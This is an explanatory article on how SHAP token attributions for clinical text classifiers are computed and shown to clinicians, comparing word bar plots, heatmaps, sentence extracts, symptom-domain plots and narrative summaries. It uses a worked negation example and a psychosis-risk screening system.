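# Presenting SHAP Token Attributions to Clinicians: Word Plots, Heatmaps, Sentence Extracts and Narrative Summaries

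## What does a SHAP value say about a word in a clinical text?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, explains a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. It divides a prediction among the model's inputs, giving each a number, called its SHAP value or attribution, that shows how far and in which direction that input moved the output. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), taking its central rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. When the model works on text, the players are tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model reads.

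When a model reads an interview transcript or a note in a patient's record and flags the patient as being at risk, the clinician who has to act on the flag needs to know why. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for interviews that screen for psychosis risk. It is the only study known to have shown the same clinicians all five of the following displays. A word-level bar plot charts the words with the largest SHAP values, without the surrounding text. A token heatmap keeps the full text and colours each token by the sign and size of its value. A sentence extract is a sentence copied from the model's input because its tokens score highest. A symptom-domain plot combines the values within each symptom category of the interview and draws one bar per category. A narrative summary is a short paragraph, written by a language model, that the system offers as an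 explanation of the prediction.

SHAP values and their display can fail separately. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) plotted SHAP values for classifiers of offensive language in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. The values were valid, but the default plots garbled the words so badly that text-recognition software misread between 82% and 98% of the characters. Most problems with clinical displays are subtler, and some begin before anything is plotted, with what the value for a single word means.

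### Hiding words from the model

To find out what a token contributes, SHAP runs the model repeatedly on versions of the text with some tokens hidden, or "masked". A language model cannot accept a sentence with gaps, so the hidden tokens must be replaced with something. According to the SHAP documentation, the standard library inserts the placeholder that the model's tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) uses for missing words, or an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. It can also replace a whole run of hidden tokens with a single placeholder.

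The baseline, or base value, is the model's output when every token is hidden, and each SHAP value is a share of the difference between the baseline and the actual output. Lundberg and Lee originally defined the base value as an average, the prediction one would expect before knowing any of the features. The library's text masker doesn't average over alternatives but produces one masked version of the text for each pattern of hidden tokens, so the baseline for a clinical note is the model's output for a string of placeholders.

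When the baseline for a SHAP value is a row of placeholders, a doctor cannot picture the patient it represents. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained a cancer-risk calculator whose inputs are clinical measurements rather than words. They could therefore choose a "baseline patient", a 40-year-old non-smoker with a body mass index of 25 and no symptoms, so that each value compared the real patient with someone a doctor can picture.

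The text baseline can also shift from one document to the next. The *text plot* page in SHAP's documentation shows a model rating four film reviews as positive or negative. The base value is about −2.2 for three of the reviews and −0.7 for the fourth, although the model is the same. This is probably because a fully masked long review is a different input from a fully masked short one. Masking works the same way on a clinical interview, so a bar of +1 in one patient's plot may start from a different base value than a bar of +1 in another's.

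This is not specific to one library. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, describes the definition of a feature's absence as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. One can replace the missing features with a fixed reference, replace them with draws from a reference population, or average the prediction over cases that share the features still present. The last two methods give the same values only when the features are independent. Words in a sentence never are. For example, the word "hearing" makes "voices" far more likely to follow. A different definition of absence would therefore give different SHAP values for the same model and the same note, and both sets would be correctly calculated.

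### The formula

Once the analyst has settled what absence means, the rest is arithmetic. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are visible, and M for the number of tokens in the text. The SHAP value of token i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of tokens that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in output when token i joins the tokens already visible. The left-hand bracket is a weight, and it equals the share of all possible orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. The formula therefore amounts to a simple procedure: reveal the tokens one by one, note how much the output moves when token i appears, do this for every possible order, and take the average. The averaging matters because a word's effect depends on what the model can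 already see.

The values sum to the model's output minus the baseline, a property called additivity. Lundberg and Lee, who call it local accuracy, proved that only one set of values has this property along with two others. The first is that a feature missing from the input gets a value of zero. The second is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, that feature's value cannot fall. The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to improvised scores, but it applies to whichever definition of absence is chosen, so it doesn't show which one to use.

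For one review on the film-review page, the base value is −2.17 and the output is 3.63, and the values of its words and phrases add up to the difference, 5.80. The largest value belongs to the word "But", at +2.49, ahead of "lovable" at +2.39 and "impressive" at +2.22. A conjunction has hardly any sentiment of its own, so its value comes from its effect on the words around it, but the number doesn't show which words those are.

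Additivity also requires the model to give the same output each time it sees the same input. A classifier like the one Fong and colleagues trained does this, but a chatbot-style language model usually doesn't, because it draws its words at random from a distribution. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that the SHAP values can then fail to add up to the correct total, since the calculation uses the same set of tokens more than once and gets a different score each time. Storing the first answer for each set and reusing it restores additivity.

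### "Not hearing voices"

A small invented example, which can be worked by hand, shows what the averaging does to a clinical phrase. Suppose a model scores psychosis risk from a text made up of the three tokens "not", "hearing" and "voices". The score is 0 with no tokens, and also for "not", "hearing" and "not hearing". It is 1.2 for "voices" and for "not voices", and 3 for "hearing voices". The full text, "not hearing voices", scores 0.6, so the model handles negation fairly well, though not perfectly.

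Three tokens can appear in six orders. Each row below gives the change in the score as each token arrives.

| Order of arrival | "not" | "hearing" | "voices" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, hearing, voices | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| not, voices, hearing | 0 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| hearing, not, voices | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| hearing, voices, not | −2.4 | 0 | +3.0 |
| voices, not, hearing | 0 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| voices, hearing, not | −2.4 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
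| **Average (SHAP value)** | **−0.8** | **+0.1** | **+1.3** |

The averages sum to 0.6, the output minus the baseline, as they must. The word with the highest value is "voices", even though the patient denies hearing voices.

The 1.3 for "voices" is the sum of its effect alone and its share of the effects of word combinations. "Voices" scores 1.2 alone. "Hearing" and "voices" together score 3, which is 1.8 more than the sum of their separate scores, and the Shapley rule gives half of that surplus, 0.9, to each word. Adding "not" to the pair lowers the score by 2.4. "Not" changes the score only when both other words are present, so the rule divides this drop equally among all three words, at −0.8 each. "Voices" therefore gets 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.3, "hearing" gets 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and "not" gets −0.8. Two-thirds of the negation's effect is counted in the values of the words it negates.

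The tall bar on "voices" does not show that the model overlooked the "not", because a chart of single words looks much the same whether a model accounts for the negation fully or only in part. Suppose a better model returned 0 for the full phrase, so that the denial cancelled the risk completely, with all other scores unchanged. The values would then be −1.0, −0.1 and +1.1, and "voices" would still have the largest value.

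A simpler method is to remove one token at a time from the full text and record the change in the score. This leave-one-out approach gives −2.4 for "not", −0.6 for "hearing" and +0.6 for "voices", which shows the effect of the negation more clearly than SHAP does. However, these values sum to −2.4, while the score is +0.6. Naudot and colleagues prove with a two-feature case that leave-one-out values need not sum to the score. "Hearing" is slightly positive under SHAP but clearly negative under leave-one-out. Both values are correct because SHAP measures how much a word adds on average across all partial versions of the text, while leave-one-out measures how much the full text's score would change without the word.

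### From three tokens to an interview

The example needed eight scores, one for each subset of three tokens. The number of subsets doubles with each added token, so twenty tokens have just over a million. Fong and colleagues cut their interview segments at 512 tokens, and a segment of that length has about 10^154 subsets, too many to compute its SHAP values exactly. Zia and Malik put the practical limit for exact computation at a few tokens, so the SHAP values that clinicians see for real documents are all approximations.

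Some approximations sample some of the subsets and estimate the rest. Lundberg and Lee's own version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the sampled outputs. The SHAP library's default for text is instead the partition method, according to *Partition explainer*, a page from an older copy of its documentation. This method builds a tree by joining neighbouring tokens into short phrases, and short phrases into longer ones, until it covers the whole text. It then divides the credit between the two halves of the text, then between the parts of each half, and so on down to single tokens. Game theorists call the results Owen values, which take the grouping into account, unlike ordinary Shapley values. With a balanced tree, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of tokens, according to the SHAP documentation, so 512 tokens would need roughly 260,000 runs.

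Grouping suits language because the credit a tightly linked phrase receives as a whole does not depend on how the model reacts to fragments of it, which are often strings no one would write. But the values now depend on the tree. In the invented example, suppose the tree joins "hearing" and "voices" before it adds "not". At the top of the tree, "not" changes the score by 0 if it is added before the pair and by −2.4 if it is added after. The average is −1.2, which leaves +1.8 for the pair, divided into +0.3 for "hearing" and +1.5 for "voices". If the tree joins "not" and "hearing" first, the values are −0.6 for "not", +0.3 for "hearing" and +0.9 for "voices". Both sets sum to 0.6, but neither matches the exact Shapley values, and the value of "voices" differs between them even though the model and the text are the same.

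How much this matters for clinical text is unknown. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), a study of image models, found that the quality of Owen values depends critically on the choice of groups, and that common ways of dividing an image violate basic consistency requirements. For text, *GrammarSHAP*, by Mosca, Demirtürk and colleagues, proposed building the tree from the sentence's grammatical structure. This seems sensible for sentences with negation, since grammar determines which words a "not" applies to.

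In practice the method often stops before it reaches single tokens. According to the text-plot page, users commonly want an explanation that takes fewer model runs than the document has tokens, and any passage the method has not split by then stays a single unit. In the film reviews, one such unit is 82 tokens long and another is 157. When a chart needs a value for each token, the library divides the unit's value equally among its tokens. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the partition method as giving every token in a span the same score. A row of identical values in a heatmap may therefore mean only that the method stopped before splitting that passage further.

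Stopping early can help as well as harm. In the review quoted above, the method left the sentence "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either" whole and gave it a value of +0.98. The sentence makes sense as a unit, as faint and mildly positive praise. Splitting the value equally among its 13 tokens would give "crap" a small positive value. Similarly, a single value of +0.6 on "not hearing voices" would mislead a reader less than the exact values of its three words do.

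### What the number does not mean

A high SHAP value for "voices" means that the model's score responds to that word in that text, given one way of defining the word's absence. Masking the word is a real experiment on the model, not the patient, so the value does not identify a cause of illness. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often. If trained interviewers used a certain phrase more often with patients already suspected of being ill, a model could learn to rely on the phrase, and SHAP would correctly give it a high value.

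A SHAP value also differs from a clinical weight, which is the importance a psychiatrist would give a symptom after considering its severity and frequency. A word's value depends on its neighbours. With the scores above, "voices" has a value of 2.1 in "hearing voices" and 1.3 when "not" precedes the phrase. If a patient mentions a symptom twice and either mention alone would raise the score as much as both together, the Shapley rule gives each mention half the credit, so a symptom mentioned throughout an interview can receive many small values. Values also depend on the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

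Readers may also mistake the number for a probability. On the film-review page the values are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a positive review, and a step in log-odds has no fixed size in percentage points. A value of +1.3 raises a probability of 50% to about 79%, but raises a probability of 2% only to about 7%. Converting the values to percentages does not solve this. Rago and colleagues did so for their cancer-risk charts and had to tell users that each figure represented "an indicative importance only". They also tested a leave-one-out method whose percentages are actual changes in predicted risk. For one fictitious patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the six changes displayed add up to about 108 percentage points, so a reader could not treat them as parts of the total risk either.

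Three terms distinguish the ways an explanation can succeed or fail. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues test it by altering the parts of a text that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes most. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and it can differ from faithfulness. In the same study, which concerned summaries and question answering rather than clinical prediction, people perceived some methods as more faithful than others, although the automated tests had rated them as similar. Over-reliance is following a model's advice when that advice is wrong.

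The phrase "not hearing voices" can involve all three. Its SHAP values are exact, so they are faithful in the sense that the formula guarantees, but they leave out the combination of words that decided the score. A bar plot with "voices" at the top is plausible to a psychiatrist because hearing voices is a textbook symptom of psychosis. The plot would look just as plausible if the denial had no effect on the model's score. If a score of 0.6 is enough to flag the patient, a clinician who accepts the flag because "voices" looks like a good reason has over-relied on the model, and the explanation contributed to this even though it contains no error.

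## What do word bar plots and coloured heatmaps show, and what do they hide?

A word-level bar plot and a token heatmap show the same SHAP values. For the invented text "not hearing voices", the values are −0.8 for "not", +0.1 for "hearing" and +1.3 for "voices". Clinicians gave both displays low ratings in the study by Fong and colleagues, who object that bar plots present "decontextualised words in isolation" and that heatmaps cover entire transcripts.

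### Making the bar plot

A word such as "cystoscopy", an examination of the bladder, may reach the model as several tokens, each with its own SHAP value. Unless the analyst combines these values, the plot shows bars for fragments instead of words. SHAP values are additive, so the analyst can sum them, although the sum may differ from the value the word would have received as a single unit. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on medical abstracts in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*. They warn that fragments, especially of numbers, may not match any unit a person can interpret.

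The plotting function then sorts the values by absolute size, so strong negative values rank beside strong positive ones. By default it draws ten features, according to the SHAP reference page. The three-token example produces a long bar for "voices", a bar about 60% as long in the opposite direction for "not", and a very short bar for "hearing".

With only three words, a reader can guess what "not" applies to, but in an interview of several thousand words, the chart doesn't show whether it applied to the voices, a question about sleep or something else. Showing only the top ten words makes this worse. If ten other words in the interview have values between 0.9 and 1.2, "voices" stays at the top but "not" loses its bar. The chart then shows the symptom without the denial, even though every number in it is correct.

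Charts that pool many documents also depend on how the SHAP values are combined. The SHAP guide to bar plots averages the absolute values of each feature, which removes the sign, so the reader can't tell whether a word usually raises or lowers the risk. The SHAP text-plot page sums absolute values over ten film reviews, which makes the word "a" look very important, partly because it is so common. Taking each token's largest single value produces a different chart from the same reviews. Readers can learn little from a hospital's published list of its model's "top words" unless they know which of these methods produced it.

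The bar plot's main advantage is speed, since a clinician can read ten bars in a few seconds however long the document is. The bars also share a zero line, so their lengths are easy to compare. This is enough to reveal some serious faults. For example, if the longest bar in a psychosis screen were for the clinic's name, a clinician could see that something had gone wrong without reading the full transcript.

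### Making the heatmap

The heatmap gives a token a red background where it raised the model's output and a blue one where it lowered it. To set the strength of the colour, the library divides the token's value by the largest absolute value in the text, as a copy of its code on Hugging Face shows. The example then looks like this in the two displays:

| Token | SHAP value | Bar plot | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
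| "not" | −0.8 | second bar, negative | blue, 62% of full strength |
| "hearing" | +0.1 | third bar, barely visible | red, 8% of full strength |
| "voices" | +1.3 | first bar, positive | red, full strength |

Because the scale is relative, the strongest token in every text gets the full colour, whether its value is 0.2 or 3. The library uses a common colour range when someone plots several texts together, but a clinician who opens one patient's record at a time will normally see each text on its own scale. The colours can show which words mattered most within a note, but two notes with equally vivid colours may have had very different effects on the model.

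According to the SHAP reference page for the heatmap, the default is to colour a phrase as one block when the separate effects of its parts are less than 1% of the effect of their combination. "Not hearing voices" is far above this threshold, since "voices" alone moves the score by 1.2. The phrase that decided the prediction is therefore shown as three pieces, each with its own colour.

The original display is interactive, and clicking a token reveals its value. A force plot above the text shows, in a single strip, how the positive and negative values move the output from the baseline to its final level. According to the library's guide, this strip gives "much more quantitative information than the text coloring". A heatmap pasted into a report or printed for a case conference loses the clickable values and often the strip too.

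Every version of the heatmap keeps the sentence intact, which is the strongest reason to use one. The reader can see that "not" comes before "voices", that the voices were the mother's and not the patient's, or that the coloured phrase belongs to the interviewer's question. A bar plot can't show any of this. The heatmap also shows tokens with weak attributions, so nobody has to decide in advance which words to include.

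However, this check covers only the text the classifier read. In the system built by Fong and colleagues, a language model first rewrote each interview segment in the third person. Colouring the rewritten text lets a clinician check only the language model's sentences, so a mistake in the rewriting would look like something the patient had said.

Colours on single tokens also leave out the relations between them. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), a study of newspaper text, describes highlighted text as very easy for readers to understand but unable to show grammatical links or dependencies between distant words. In "not hearing voices", the reader sees a blue word and a red word and links them using their knowledge of English. The model may have linked them differently. The better model in the earlier example cancels the risk completely, but the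 main change in its heatmap would be a stronger blue on "not", at 91% of full strength instead of 62%.

### Which words reach the top

Both displays are only as useful as the words they emphasise. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) examined those words in real hospital notes. They trained a classifier on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They explained its predictions with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a relative of SHAP. LIME hides random sets of words, records how the classifier's score changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each word's value is its coefficient in that linear model.

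For 20 of the notes, Miok and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked tokens one at a time. The classifier's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two removals and hardly changed after the third or fourth. Removing random tokens lowered it more gently. A list of ten "important" words may contain six or seven that make little difference. Part of the levelling off could come from the order of removal, because there may be little confidence left to lose once the decisive words are gone. The result is still a reason to show the sizes of the values, as a bar plot does, and not just a ranked list.

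The pattern probably holds for SHAP too, because it depends largely on how the classifier uses its input. But its exact shape depends on the ranking, so it would need to be measured again with SHAP values.

Second, Miok and colleagues found that the 200 top tokens from 20 notes included some with little meaning of their own, such as underscores, numbers and the words "and", "Your" and "no". After they filtered out symbols and stopwords (common function words), the list contained plausible clinical terms such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral".

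Filtering makes the list look much better, but it can remove "no", one of the most important words in a clinical note. A filter that deletes it from "no blood in urine" leaves "blood" and "urine", and a similar filter would reduce the three-token example to "hearing" and "voices". Miok and colleagues themselves warn that filtering can discard expressions that make sense only in context, and suggest detecting medical phrases before removing anything. A heatmap needs the filter less because it shows "no" within its sentence.

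SHAP can also rank function words highly. In the film review quoted earlier, where "But" came first, "is" ranks fourth at +1.68. In another review on the same page, "is also" has the largest value, +1.60, while "superb" has only +0.72. In the medical abstracts that Zhou and colleagues studied, by contrast, the top SHAP tokens included sensible terms such as "cohort", "pilot" and "blind". How often function words come first seems to depend on the model and the texts, so the counts from the kidney-stone notes can't be applied directly to other models or texts.

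In their third test, Miok and colleagues wrote a note about a fictional 65-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain, and used LIME to produce 500 versions with words removed. The classifier gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One version, which scored 0.778, was ungrammatical and lacked much of the original content, including her shortness of breath and the plan to admit her. An explanation built from such scores depends partly on the model's output for texts that no doctor would write.

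This objection applies to SHAP in principle, because SHAP also scores texts with some words hidden. The figure of 86 in 500 doesn't apply to SHAP, which hides different combinations of words and usually inserts placeholders. The result is also weaker than it first appears, because the broken version still mentions diabetes, chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin, so a high score for it is not absurd. The classifier was also trained only on patients with kidney stones, and the imaginary patient had none, so some of the misplaced confidence may come from the classifier rather than the explanation method.

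The instability finding transfers least. LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same note can give different values. Miok and colleagues present no repeated runs, however, and say their tests show the problem only "indirectly". Kernel SHAP also samples, so it could vary too. The partition method follows a fixed tree, so running it twice on the same note with the same classifier and settings should give the same values.

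There is some evidence that SHAP is also unsteady in another way. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compared saved plots for a classifier that labels texts as positive or negative. The SHAP values often looked noisy from token to token and less stable than those of integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from an empty input to the real one. This was a judgement by eye on non-clinical texts, and it doesn't show that SHAP values change when someone repeats the calculation.

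### How far the ranking depends on the method

Zhou and colleagues measured how much attribution methods disagree on medical text. Their classifier judges whether a published study is methodologically rigorous, a task for medical librarians and researchers rather than a decision about a patient. They chose 200 abstracts spread evenly across the classifier's range of predicted probabilities, so that difficult cases were well represented, and calculated a value for each of 80,901 tokens with both the SHAP partition method and integrated gradients. They also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to mask tokens, read the classifier's new scores and assign an importance to each token.

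To test faithfulness, the researchers hid tokens in the order each method ranked them and averaged the resulting changes in the predicted probability. SHAP scored 0.222 and integrated gradients 0.225, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet the two sets of token values had a correlation of only 0.367, and their rankings a correlation of 0.275, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Kendall's tau, a third measure of agreement, was 0.192, which means the two methods put roughly six in ten pairs of tokens in the same order, compared with five in ten by chance.

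A clinician could therefore see two noticeably different heatmaps of the same abstract, from the same classifier, and be unable to choose between them using the faithfulness score. Integrated gradients was better at finding tokens that raised the probability of rigour, while SHAP was better at finding tokens that lowered it.

The two methods may disagree less about the most important words. Most tokens in an abstract have values near zero, and their order is close to arbitrary, which lowers the correlations. Among tokens that appeared often, both methods highlighted words about study design, such as "randomly" and "blind", which a short bar plot would show. SHAP's settings may also have contributed to the disagreement. SHAP used only 86 masked versions of a 512-token text, so many tokens probably shared a value with the rest of their passage, whereas integrated gradients calculates a value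 for each token separately. A heatmap colours all 512 tokens, so it includes more of the values on which the methods disagree than a bar plot of the top ten does.

GPT-4o did much worse. Its faithfulness scores were 0.025 and 0.029 under two sets of instructions, and its values barely correlated with those of the other two methods. It treated "pilot" as a sign of rigour, whereas SHAP, integrated gradients and the human appraisal criteria all count the word against a study. GPT-4o was also given more masked versions of each text than SHAP was, so a lack of data does not explain the result. The experiment tested only one model, from 2024, and does not show how well newer ones would do. Still, it gives reason not to accept a chatbot's own list of influential words just because the list looks reasonable.

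### Misreading coloured words

Readers can also misjudge a display whose values are right. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word in a shade of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades came from random numbers, which suited a study of whether people could read the importance shown to them, whatever its source.

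The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the answers, so people did read the display broadly as intended. Several things that should have made no difference also changed the ratings:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters, probably because they cover a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences seemed less important.
- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the others in the sentence.
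- Ratings rose as the session went on.
- Words with strongly positive or negative meanings seemed more important than neutral ones.

The last effect suggests that people partly answered a different question, namely how important the word would be to them. One worker gave a red full stop a rating of 3 because it was unclear why a full stop should matter. Psychiatrists know far more about psychosis than these workers knew about review classifiers, and a psychiatrist who expects "voices" to matter could overestimate the importance its colour represents, though nobody has tested this. Some workers also treated a very pale word as if it had no colour, and "hearing" in the three-token example would be treated the same way.

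A second study, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time, but not of rank. In a third study, 60 people saw colours based on integrated gradients instead of random numbers, and word length and rank again had effects.

The third study also tested bars. Each word had a bar in a separate area with fixed marks for 0 and 1, so long words took up no more of the chart than short ones. The effect of word length disappeared, but most other distortions remained, including the effect of rank, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed marks to reduce. They also tried correcting the colours in advance by strengthening those that people tend to underrate. This removed the drift over the session but replaced the word-length effect with a different one.

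Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, went on to test whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. In "New York", for example, a strong colour on "New" might make "York" look more important than its own colour indicates. In a study with 64 participants and random colours, a strongly coloured word on the left had this effect when it belonged to the same phrase. Strongly coloured neighbours outside the phrase made a word look less important.

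A further 36 participants saw real SHAP values, so their ratings are the most direct evidence for the heatmaps discussed here. Word length again distorted the ratings. The influence of neighbouring words was less clear than with random colours, since only the word to the right within the same phrase had a statistically significant effect. Participants rated weakly coloured words closer to that neighbour and words of medium strength further from it. If this applied to "hearing voices", readers would rate the faint "hearing" as more important because of the bright "voices" on its right. This distortion might happen to give them a more accurate picture of the model, which does respond to the two words together.

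In all these experiments, lay people read single sentences and reported what they thought had mattered to the model, but made no decisions. The effects could be smaller in clinicians who use the same display every day, or larger in a long transcript. The results also do not settle which of the two displays to use, because Schuff and colleagues tested bars that accompanied a sentence of about eleven words or fewer, not a chart of ten words taken out of an interview. Such a chart avoids the problem of word area but removes the context.

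People may also dislike the format they read more accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues asked five medical experts to classify 200 research abstracts each by type of study. The displays showed attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model connects tokens, rather than SHAP values. The weights appeared as background colour, as darker or lighter text, or as a bar under each word. The experts also worked with plain text.

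The experts found the highlighted words of little help in any form, and the bars helped least. For systematic reviews, background colour scored 2.58 out of 5 and bars 1.75. Bars also caused the most frustration, at 49 on a 100-point scale, compared with 30 for background colour and 28 for plain text. The model's predicted probability scored above 4 throughout. These results do show that people can dislike a display even when it removes a distortion, but they are weak evidence against bar plots in general, because only five people took part and bars squeezed between lines of text are harder to read than a separate chart.

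### Right-to-left scripts

In a bar plot for Arabic, Persian, Urdu or Hebrew, the word labels may be unreadable. The garbled labels that Zia and Malik found have two causes. The plotting software can put the letters in the wrong order, and in the Arabic script it can also fail to join them, so a word appears as a string of isolated letters. Hebrew letters do not join, so only the ordering problem affects Hebrew. Urdu is the hardest case because its usual style of writing sets the joined letters along a sloping line.

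The faults occur in versions 3.10.8 and earlier of Matplotlib, the library that draws SHAP's charts. Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixes them, reducing the share of misread Arabic characters from 82% to about 1%. But many programmers had already added a workaround that rearranges the letters before plotting. The new version rearranges them again, so Arabic labels that were readable before the upgrade become unreadable, without an error message. The workaround never helped with Urdu. Zia and Malik offer a replacement for the drawing step that works with both versions.

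Their tests covered charts of hate-speech classifiers but not the token heatmap. The SHAP library produces the heatmap as a web page, so the browser arranges the letters instead of Matplotlib. Word fragments remain hard to display in these languages in any format, because a piece of an Arabic-script word has no correct written form of its own. Even with perfect labels, a bar plot runs from left to right and puts the words on the left, which an Arabic reader reaches last.

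## How are token values turned into sentence extracts and symptom-domain plots?

Word bar plots omit the sentence around each word, and heatmaps require the clinician to read the whole text. Sentence extracts and symptom-domain plots avoid both problems by combining the SHAP values of many tokens, either within one sentence or across all the parts of an interview about one symptom. Fong and colleagues averaged the values for both. Averaging can hide a long sentence or a strong symptom, and in their system the average also describes a text that the patient never spoke.

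### Psychosis risk and the PSYCHS interview

People at clinical high risk for psychosis are mostly teenagers and young adults who have weaker or briefer forms of psychotic symptoms, such as growing suspicion or occasionally hearing voices, but no psychotic disorder. About 20% of them develop one within two years and 35% within ten (Woods, Parker and colleagues, *Development of the PSYCHS*, 2023).

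The PSYCHS interview merges two older ones. The interviewer asks fixed questions, with follow-ups, about 15 symptoms: eight kinds of unusual belief, six kinds of unusual perception, and disorganised speech. Each symptom gets a score from 0 to 6, where 3 to 5 is the at-risk range and 6 is psychotic. The interviewer does not average the scores, so a single symptom in the at-risk range can be enough for the at-risk label if it is recent and frequent and meets a few other conditions.

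### From transcript to prediction

Fong and colleagues had 943 English transcripts of these interviews (the abstract says 944) from 581 people aged 12 to 30. Trained research assistants had labelled 83.6% as at risk and the rest as healthy controls.

The system first divides each transcript into the 15 symptom domains. Because PSYCHS questions come in a fixed order, it looks for the interviewer's standard questions using fuzzy string matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are. It accepts a match at 80% similarity. Two people also divided 50 transcripts by hand, and the automatic division had an F1 score of 0.817 against theirs, where 1 would mean that every passage was in the right domain and none was missing. A 90% threshold did equally well, while a 70% threshold scored only 0.341.

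Some passages therefore end up in the wrong domain. An example in the paper's appendix puts a question about hearing or seeing things that others can't under P2 (suspiciousness), although the PSYCHS puts hearing voices under P9. This may just be a mistake in the illustration, but a real error of this kind would add the token values from a patient's account of hearing voices to the bar for suspiciousness, and the clinician couldn't tell from the plot.

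Next, Fong and colleagues use a small language model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite each segment in the third person. They first prompt it to write one paragraph covering the question and the detailed answer, then prompt it to add anything important that the draft missed. They rewrite the segments because the classifier was pretrained mostly on ordinary prose, which is very different from transcribed conversation.

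The classifier is BERT, an older and much smaller language model that researchers often train to sort texts into categories. It labels each rewritten segment "at risk" or "healthy", and the interview gets the label given to most of its segments. Fong and colleagues also tried two variants, ClinicalBERT and MentalBERT, which were trained on clinical and mental-health text.

All three versions were right in more than 90% of the test interviews, but a system that always answered "at risk" would be right about 84% of the time on data like these. Recall, the share of at-risk interviews the system flags, and specificity, the share of healthy controls it clears, are more informative. Without the division into domains or the rewriting, ClinicalBERT had a recall of 96% and a specificity of only 40%. The full system had a recall of 93% and a specificity of 81%. Part of the gain in specificity may come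 from the test data. The published percentages fit 48 healthy controls in the first test and 31 in the second, so the two versions apparently were not tested on the same interviews.

### Choosing the sentence

For a person it has flagged, the system shows the sentence with the highest average net SHAP value, which is the sum of the sentence's positive and negative token values divided by the number of tokens. In the paper's example, listed under ideas of guilt, that sentence describes someone "constantly dwelling on past problems".

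The extract fixes the worst fault of the word bar plot, which is that it shows words without their context. The token values in the invented text "not hearing voices" add up to +0.6. If this text were selected as the extract, the clinician would read the denial together with the symptom and could see that the model had treated a denial as evidence of risk.

Dividing by length creates a new problem. Consider two invented sentences from a rewritten interview, counting each word as one token:

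| Sentence | Tokens | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most evenings she hears a man's voice commenting on what she is doing, although nobody else is in the house." | 20 | +0.60 | 0.03 |
| "She feels watched at work." | 5 | +0.30 | 0.06 |

The first sentence moved the score twice as far and is much more informative to a psychiatrist, but the system would show the second. Words such as "although" and "in the house" lower the average without reducing the voice's contribution to the score.

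The result also depends on punctuation. Suppose the first seven words of the first sentence contribute +0.50 to its total. If Mistral-7B had put a full stop after "voice" and the values had stayed the same, the sentence "Most evenings she hears a man's voice" would average 0.07 and rank first. Only the language model's sentence length would have changed, not the patient's experience or the classifier's response to it.

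Ranking sentences by their totals would avoid this, but it would favour long sentences, including those with many tiny values. A simple remedy would be to show the top two or three sentences by each rule, along with their totals. The totals matter because some sentence always comes first, even when no sentence contributed much. An extract worth +0.30 is three quarters of the segment's total if that total is +0.40, but only a tenth if it is +3.

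The rule also selects only the sentence that raised the risk score most, and only for people the system has flagged. A sentence that strongly lowered the score, such as one explaining that the voices came from a neighbour's radio, would never appear.

### One bar per symptom

In the symptom-domain plot, each bar's length is the domain's mean net SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the domain pushed the prediction towards "at risk" or "healthy". Fong and colleagues don't say whether they averaged over tokens, sentences or chunks of text, and the choice would change the bars.

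Netting is a bigger problem for domains than for sentences, because a domain covers many separate experiences. Suppose that in the auditory perception domain, a patient describes a voice calling her name (+0.9) and says that it happens only as she falls asleep (−0.8). The net value is +0.1, which could also be the value of a domain in which she said nothing of interest. The plot makes the auditory domain look unimportant, even though it contains the most important evidence in the interview, both for and against. Showing two bars per domain, one for the positive total and one for the negative, would solve this but make the chart busier.

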